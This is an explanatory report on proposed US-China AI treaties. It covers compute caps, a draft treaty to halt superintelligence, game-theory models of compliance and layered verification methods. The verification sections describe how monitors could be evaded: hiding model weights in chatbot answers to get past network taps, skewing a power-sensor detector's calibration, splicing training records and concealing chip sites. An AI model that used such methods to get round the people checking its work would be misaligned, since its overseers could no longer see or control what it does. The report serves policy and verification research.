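An incident channel leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. A binding limit would take away some of that freedom, so each government would want to know exactly what it was giving up and for how long. The main proposals differ widely on both points:

| Design | What it forbids | Whom it binds | When it applies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
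| Red line on a use | For example, letting AI order a nuclear launch | Governments and armed forces | From the start | Usually never |
| Red line on a capability | For example, AI that copies itself without permission | Developers | When a test finds the ability | Usually never |
| Compute cap | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Anyone with enough chips | When a run reaches the limit | When the parties change the number |
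| Slowdown of automated AI research | Going faster than an agreed pace | Frontier developers | When AI starts to speed up its own development | When safety work has caught up |
| Halt to superintelligence | Superintelligence, and often the work that leads to it | Every country | From the start | When experts agree that it is safe |
| Joint project | Dangerous development outside a shared laboratory | Everyone except that laboratory | Above a set level of compute or risk | Possibly never |

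A red line is an AI capability or use that the parties agree never to build or permit. Red lines on uses are the easiest to agree on, because a government only has to give orders to its own officials and officers. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a starting point for US-Chinese cooperation. Autonomous weapons might come next. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials, meeting in New York, urged states to begin negotiating a binding agreement that November.

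Red lines on capabilities are harder to comply with than compute caps, because a developer can cross one by accident. Training can produce a model that is able to copy itself even if nobody intended it, and tests can reveal this ability only after the model exists. Engineers can estimate the size of a training run before they start it, so they can tell in advance whether it would exceed a compute cap.

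*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft treaty that drew on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Some later proposals add a joint project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two that would allow only an international laboratory to train models above a compute threshold, which is 10²³ FLOP in one and 10²⁴ in the other. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so under either plan only the shared laboratory could have built it. Both countries would own the results, which would give them less reason to race. But their engineers would also learn methods they could take home, and whoever ran the laboratory would control the world's most powerful AI and have no competitor.

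### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also calls for a ban, on the grounds that there is no technical way to control AI that is vastly smarter than people. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026).

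In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show what a binding treaty on AI might contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, and think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so most of the draft restricts the steps that might lead to it.

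The proposed treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, show its code and data, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty.

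These limits are strict. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about six times the maximum compute, and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expected 2025 methods to become dangerous, to leave a margin for error.

Most of the monitoring concerns chips. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to find and move such groups and submit a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. A developer could hide a smaller group, but 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

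The draft also bans research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into faster AI chips. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. To enforce the ban, inspectors could interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of them work at the top AI companies.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could disrupt a dangerous project themselves.

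The veto weakens inspections. Inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To compensate, the draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once safety researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree on the methods, and an internationally monitored project can take over development. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, so they would begin with transparency measures and add the limits in stages.

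### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of frontier AI companies, is much more modest. It appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

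The letter is about automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. If each generation speeds up development of the next, abilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they are asking for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause.

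The letter does not describe these tools or specify how fast is too fast, who would decide to slow down, or when development could speed up again. It mentions the pressure on each country but does not name China. This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. The signatories disagree with one another. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the laboratories to start voluntarily, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers having a plan to panicking.

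Limiting the pace of AI development would require a way to measure it. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have thresholds above which a model warrants extra caution, but that they share no benchmark. A cap on the compute used in each run would not be enough, because a thousand AI agents could each run experiments well below 10²² FLOP and still find a much better way to train a model. A limit on the total compute a company spends on such research would cover these experiments, but inspectors would then need to know how the company was using its chips throughout the day.

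The benefit of a slowdown also depends on how it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. A 24-month pause by both lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish development afterwards can also end the danger from the other's programme. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, the chance is 79 percent, so under these assumptions a pause that ended in another race would achieve almost nothing.

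Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* repeats the objection that an agreement nobody can verify would slow only the United States, but the letter asks for tools, not an agreement.

### When would a rival keep its promise?

*Agreements Have a Clock* also asks when a self-interested country would keep to a pause. In this table, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

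| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if neither side gets ahead. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. Its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

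Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0. The terms of a treaty can change this. The next table compares keeping the treaty with breaking it while the rival complies, before the cost of monitoring:

| Terms of the treaty | Keep it | Break it | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 2.5 | 3.2 | No |
| 40% chance of detection, and the rival may restart | 2.5 | 2.32 | Yes |
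| 40% chance of detection, but the rival must keep waiting | 2.5 | 3.2 | No |
| No monitoring, but the winner gives up a quarter of the prize | 2.5 | 2.4 | Yes, if the winner pays |

Detection helps because a rival that notices in time will restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 40 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 2.32. Cheating and complying are worth the same when the chance of detection is about 32 percent, so monitoring can deter a calculating government even if it would miss two violations out of three. It offers much less protection against a government that miscalculates.

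In this model, the right to withdraw provides the only penalty for cheating. A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. Open withdrawal is not tempting because it sends both countries back to the race. But the withdrawal clause must release both at the same moment. If one could leave at once while the other had to wait six months, leaving would be a legal way to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also argues that verification makes an agreement more stable if it prevents a defector from building a large lead.

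Sharing the benefits reduces the temptation to advance alone. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, advancing alone would bring 0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4, slightly less than complying would. But a country that had just gained control over everyone else might refuse to share. Benefits that arrive during the pause are more credible. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, only members may run large groups of AI chips, so a government that left would risk losing services its hospitals and companies already used.

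Even a well-monitored treaty can fail if the two sides expect it to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares the adoption of safe practices to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other does. With a 40 percent chance of detection, a country in this model should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to comply. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, the threshold is only 11 percent, because winning the race is much less attractive.

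Monitoring also becomes more expensive as a pause continues. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy. But both sides keep adding chips, so after two years it would need less than six months, and inspectors would have to catch a violation about twice as fast. On the baseline numbers, enough monitoring initially costs each country 0.86, compared with a gain of 1.5 from cooperating. By month 19 the cost exceeds the gain, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months, still far short of the five-year pause in a plan by the AI Futures Project. A treaty that also limited new chips could last longer.

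Gan admits that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, cheating would have no advantage over complying, even without monitoring. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. But in the simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused rival still finishes development second, so cheating helps only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. A treaty therefore depends heavily on what leaders think they could do with such a lead, and Trump has said that the race will have only a winner and a loser.

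### What could go wrong with a treaty?

**A fixed compute cap becomes less effective each year.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹. A training run that small would fall below the draft's monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could finish it in about three days. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

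This is why the draft bans research as well. But a few people with ordinary equipment might still discover a better method without anyone noticing, and Scher and colleagues accept that checking on research would be difficult. Some models also give better answers when they do more computing per question, which a cap on training does not limit. The draft looks more workable as a way to gain several years than as a permanent barrier.

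**Both countries could object to how a cap would affect the American lead.** American companies could keep using models like Grok 4 while Chinese developers could not legally build equally capable ones, so China might think the treaty kept it permanently behind. Americans might complain that their advantage in compute would no longer produce better models. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American technological lead, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse for everyone.

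Waiting until the two countries are equal might not help. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either side gains from the agreement.

**Other countries might not join.** The Korea Times puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else, more than enough to break a low cap. A thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under four weeks at half speed. One such run would not produce superintelligence with today's methods, but Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest developer to reach the frontier within a couple of years if the United States and China were the only countries to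 stop.

The United States and China would offer treaty members security and supervised access to AI, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. They could probably persuade most countries this way, but a nuclear-armed state with its own chips would be much harder to persuade. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

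**Enforcement could start a conflict.** The draft asks members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries outside the treaty. If American hackers shut down a foreign data centre because they suspected a banned training run, they might also cut off a hospital, and the country's government would probably treat the shutdown as an attack. Sabotage against a nuclear power carries the same danger of escalation as it does under mutual assured AI malfunction.

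A written limit removes one danger of that standoff, because governments no longer have to guess which projects would provoke an attack. The complaints procedure also gives the accused time to explain. But the low cap weakens the threat of force. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty but probably hurt nobody, so a rival would hardly believe that the United States would risk a war over it. The rival would more readily believe that American companies would start building again.

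## How could each side check that the other complies?

The United States would need evidence of a banned training run in China before it could respond. A treaty could require each government to report where its AI chips are and what they are used for. Verification is how the other side would check whether the report is true.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the reported chips did the reported work, that this work obeyed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that the country has no large stock of unreported chips. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of the reported chips achieves little if the government can hide 10,000 others.

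Baker and colleagues aim to catch only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 3,000 of them would perform almost 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, nearly ten times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Enforcing that cap would therefore require checks that can detect smaller projects.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle perform all four checks, so one layer might catch what another misses.

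### Security features inside the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job the chip runs and stop the owner from deleting entries. A related feature, Confidential Computing, runs a program in a protected part of the chip that the owner cannot see into. An American inspector could use it to run a safety test on a Chinese model. The inspector would learn only the result, and the developer would not see the test questions.

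This layer would show the most detail about what the reported chips did. It could also deal with hidden chips if every chip needed a regular licence from the inspectors and slowed down without one. But whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

Some of this technology exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and AISI has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. A hostile government would be a much harder test than a willing partner. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust American-designed chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Engineers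 usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Network taps

A network tap copies data that chips or servers send each other. It is a separate device, so engineers could add some versions to existing chips, and both governments could examine the design beforehand. If the traffic did not match the reported work, inspectors would know that something was wrong. But the copied data would include some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so it could be analyzed only on computers that both sides had secured.

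The volume of data is another problem. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that the chips ran only the reported program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler tap that covers only the lines between a data centre and the outside world. The device sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. With 3,200 such checks, the inspector would have a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who misreported one record in a thousand.

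Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the developer can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. To generate a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

This tap would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not stop the work itself. A developer could still hide the results in a chatbot's answers, because a model often has several almost equally good choices for the next word, and each choice can carry a little hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Developers could prevent most of this smuggling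 by making a model's answers exactly repeatable, and DeepSeek has published software for doing so. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not yet built one.

Inspectors could also limit the network instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The links within a group would be fast, but those between groups would carry only enough data to answer users' questions, far too little to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would need to visit the building but would never see the developer's code. This would work well for a high compute cap but not for a very low one, because a single group of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed could reach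 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

### Power sensors

Sensors outside chips can measure their electricity use or temperature. Inspectors could use these readings to count the hours the chips were active, then ask the developer to account for those hours.

Inspectors could compare a reported training run with the chip-hours available, but the result depends on how fast they assume the chips ran. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the developer reports a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If inspectors assume the chips worked at 40 percent of top speed, the run would have taken 625,000 chip-hours, and the developer has to account for the other 95,000. But if the chips actually reached 50 percent, the run took only 500,000 chip-hours. The developer could have used another 125,000 for secret work, and the inspectors would have attributed those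 hours to the reported run. The right assumption is hard to choose because chips can run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of top speed, depending on the job and the equipment.

The pattern of electricity use can reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded about 23 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, either answering prompts or standing idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It needed no examples of cheating, whereas an earlier detector that learned from examples caught only 43 percent of cases of one disguise it had not seen.

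The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors would have to make on the developer's chips. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples of training to these, a minute and a half in total, made the program miss every case of one disguise. The program still raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it was failing.

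False alarms could also be a burden. The program raised one in almost nine hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many sensors at once. A bigger doubt is that the test used only one chip, a small model and hiding methods that did not adapt to the detector. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from its power use will be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it, but easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

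### Rerunning a sample of the work

Power readings reveal few secrets, but they cannot show whether a chip trained the particular model in the report. Inspectors could check this by repeating parts of the training.

During the training run, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the code and the data used between them, and gives the inspectors a hash of each. The hashes do not reveal the model, but they stop the developer from changing the records later. The inspectors then choose some intervals between snapshots at random. For each one, the developer loads the first snapshot, the code and the data onto a separate cluster of computers, which repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

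If the developer faked 5 percent of the intervals, 60 random checks would find at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, however long the training run was. Checking 60 of 1,000 intervals means repeating 6 percent of the work. Dividing the same run into 100,000 shorter intervals reduces that to 0.06 percent, but the developer has to store a hundred times as many snapshots.

Both sides must trust the cluster. If Chinese inspectors controlled it alone, they could copy an American company's model, and if the company controlled it alone, it could program the cluster to report a match every time. Baker and colleagues therefore want the inspectors to supply and guard the chips while the company guards the room. The company would check people as they left and block every cable and radio signal except the one that carried the result.

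Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order". Different types of chip give slightly different results, so an American training run would be easiest to repeat on American chips, which Chinese inspectors might suspect of containing a backdoor. Inspectors could use other chips and allow for small differences, but a cheater might exploit that allowance.

A developer could also cheat by joining the records of two training runs. Only the interval containing the join would fail a check, and checking 60 of 1,000 intervals would have a 6 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore need tests that take little enough computing power to run on every interval, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights. The developer could also write "training" code that merely copies in weights it prepared earlier. Researchers have proposed defences against both tricks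 but have done only limited testing of them.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that makes each check smaller. It records results at the boundaries between blocks of the model as well as over time, so a checker can repeat a few steps of one block inside a chip's protected area. AFTUNE is meant for customers who want to know that a company trained the model they paid for. A government trying to evade a treaty could put much more effort into breaking the protected area than such a company would.

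### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Developing a frontier model takes many people. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out the technicians who maintain the data centres. A government that breaks a treaty has to keep everyone involved quiet.

**Whistleblower programmes** would give employees a safe way to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff some of what their employer has told inspectors, and having inspectors regularly meet staff in person. If everyone attends these meetings, attendance does not mark anyone as an informer. Rewards and anonymous reporting could also help. Employees might reveal more than the treaty requires, so the two sides would agree on a narrow set of questions.

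**Interviews** could catch violations that employees do not mean to reveal, for example if two engineers give different accounts of what a cluster was doing in March. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

**National intelligence** includes spies, intercepted messages and hacking. It is the only layer that could work without the other side's cooperation, and no agreement limits which secrets a government can take this way. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the spy.

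Governments could use all three layers soon, because they need little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen and monitored staff. They will also become weaker as AI systems take over more of the research, since fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. They still support the technical layers. Someone who worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so a secret weakness in a chip would probably have many witnesses.

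### What could start before the technology is ready?

Baker and colleagues assume that a determined state will try to cheat, as do Scher and Thiergart. Both teams also conclude that most of the technical methods need substantial research before they can be used, but they disagree about what to rely on until then.

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. Using existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues would start with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They list cameras and searches for hidden data centres only as supplements, because a state could get around them. The two approaches complement each other, because a country that smuggled chips past a camera would need staff to do it, and those staff could report it.

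However, inspections expose secrets, because a person walking through a data centre sees much more than a device that sends out only hashes would reveal. An American government that refuses to show Chinese testers an unreleased model is unlikely to want Chinese inspectors in the building where a company trains it. Better devices could therefore make an agreement politically easier as well as more reliable.

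Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are secure processors that sit beside AI chips and check their computations. They have received little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for them in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025 that also covered other kinds of hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Governments could also gain experience from chip export rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods such as locating a chip by how quickly it answers distant servers could later support international agreements.

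### Could a country hide 10,000 chips?

All this monitoring covers only chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that most of the attention goes to monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as inspectors need to find smaller amounts of compute.

A secret site with 10,000 H100s would draw 14 MW at 1.4 kW per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW including servers and network equipment, or 1.5 kW per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW per chip.

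At 40 percent of top speed, the chips would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year, roughly six times GPT-4's estimated training compute. The site would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Matching the estimate for Grok 4 would take it four years, so it could not overtake the frontier with the methods of 2025.

The six layers differ greatly in their chances of finding it:

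| Layer | Could it find the site? |
|---|---|
| Chip security features | Only if the hidden chips have them and need a licence to run |
| Network taps and power sensors | Not directly, because nobody has attached them to the hidden chips |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly, through builders, electricians or technicians |
| Interviews | Only if inspectors can reach someone who knows about the site |
| National intelligence | Probably, if the owner has not disguised it |

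Satellites are the most obvious tool for intelligence agencies. A site of this size would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a small building. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The secret site, at 14 MW, would be only slightly above that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW threshold comes from this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

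A government could also hide the site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Electricity records might show a steady load of 14 MW, but many ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines have the same load, and the other country's power company would have to share the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be hard to conceal.

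The seabed would be a poor place to hide a data centre. Teague and colleagues find that ships and satellites would struggle to detect a working underwater data centre, but would have a better chance during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay cables. Repairs would be a bigger problem for the owner. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would have an interruption about every five hours. Because of these interruptions, a hidden site on land needs technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

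Inspectors could look for missing chips instead of a building, the approach Scher and Thiergart prefer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think inspectors could trace much of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for, and the secret site would need 1 percent of those.

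Several weak methods could together give inspectors a useful chance of finding a hidden site. If satellites, electricity records, chip records, whistleblowers and spies each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41 percent. But the methods are not fully independent, because a site inside a military base, with vetted staff and its own power station, would weaken most of them at once.

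### Scattered chips and better algorithms

A government could spread its chips across many small sites instead of building one large one. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so 10,000 would fill 100 containers, each drawing about 0.14 MW. Analysts could not tell these containers from other small commercial installations in satellite images. Training one model across so many sites is slower and harder, but Scher and Thiergart expect the methods to improve. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

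New chips are easier to control than old ones, which are already scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would also need access to factories in China, whose output is small today but would matter more as other supplies came under control. Tracking new chips would not recover the old ones, which would remain useful until they broke down or became obsolete.

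Better algorithms would make every hidden chip more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, after two years the secret site could do in one year what once took about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could prevent dangerous AI indefinitely. They see it as a way to make sure governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before they spread.

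To enforce the draft treaty's ban on such research, inspectors would have to check what people were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore monitor large experiments and keep in touch with the leading researchers. But the paper also predicts that AI systems will automate much of this research. Contact with human researchers would then be less useful, because AI systems doing the work on hidden chips could not defect or be interviewed.

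The two countries could also check each other's safety research. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause remains worthwhile for about 25 months, instead of less than 19, if both do matching amounts of safety research and can verify it. This would require a different kind of inspection, because each side would have to prove that its research was useful. Measuring compute would not be enough, since worthless experiments could use as much of it as good ones.

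### Military sites

Military AI is hard to verify partly because much of it is small. Baker and colleagues note that a narrow military application may not need a large model. Software that picks targets for a missile battery might run on a few chips, far below the scale their six layers cover. Those layers could therefore do little to confirm that humans control nuclear weapons, or that an AI system did not start a military operation.

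Large military data centres raise different problems. A list of a country's AI data centres would help a rival choose targets, especially one that had threatened to sabotage AI projects. Armed forces also often run their own computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to make companies that rent out compute report suspicious customers, as banks must, but notes that this would miss chips that an organisation runs on its own premises.

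Inspectors could treat a refusal to open a base as a violation, as they sometimes do in nuclear agreements, but neither government is likely to sign a treaty that opens all its bases to inspection. A treaty could instead allow each side a fixed number of military chips that nobody inspects, and count the chips as they arrive. The number would have to be very low, because even 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

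## Do chip export controls help or hinder cooperation?

The United States already restricts AI chips, and counts some of them, without a treaty, through export controls that forbid the sale of listed technology to listed buyers or require a licence for it. These controls hold back Chinese developers and give American negotiators something to offer. They also give Chinese officials their best evidence that the United States wants to keep China behind, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

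### From the first controls to the sale of H200 chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US chip export controls. It released its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. That rule covered advanced chips, computers, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

At first the controls applied only to chips that had both very high processing speed and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and began to rely mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the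 number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | TPP becomes the main measure, and the controls follow Chinese companies abroad |
| December 2024 | New limits on chipmaking equipment and fast memory |
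| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" extends licensing to most of the world |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider licences for H200-class chips for China |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese companies' foreign offices need licences too |
| November 2026 | The controls extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls in January 2026. Officials no longer presume that they will refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200. The new policy covers chips up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. It does not cover Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Trump had announced the H200 sales a month earlier and said that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. He did not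 ask China for a commitment on AI safety in return.

### What the rule of November 16, 2026 covers

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one abroad. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

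BIS released an interim final rule against such rentals on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

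National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into chips:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

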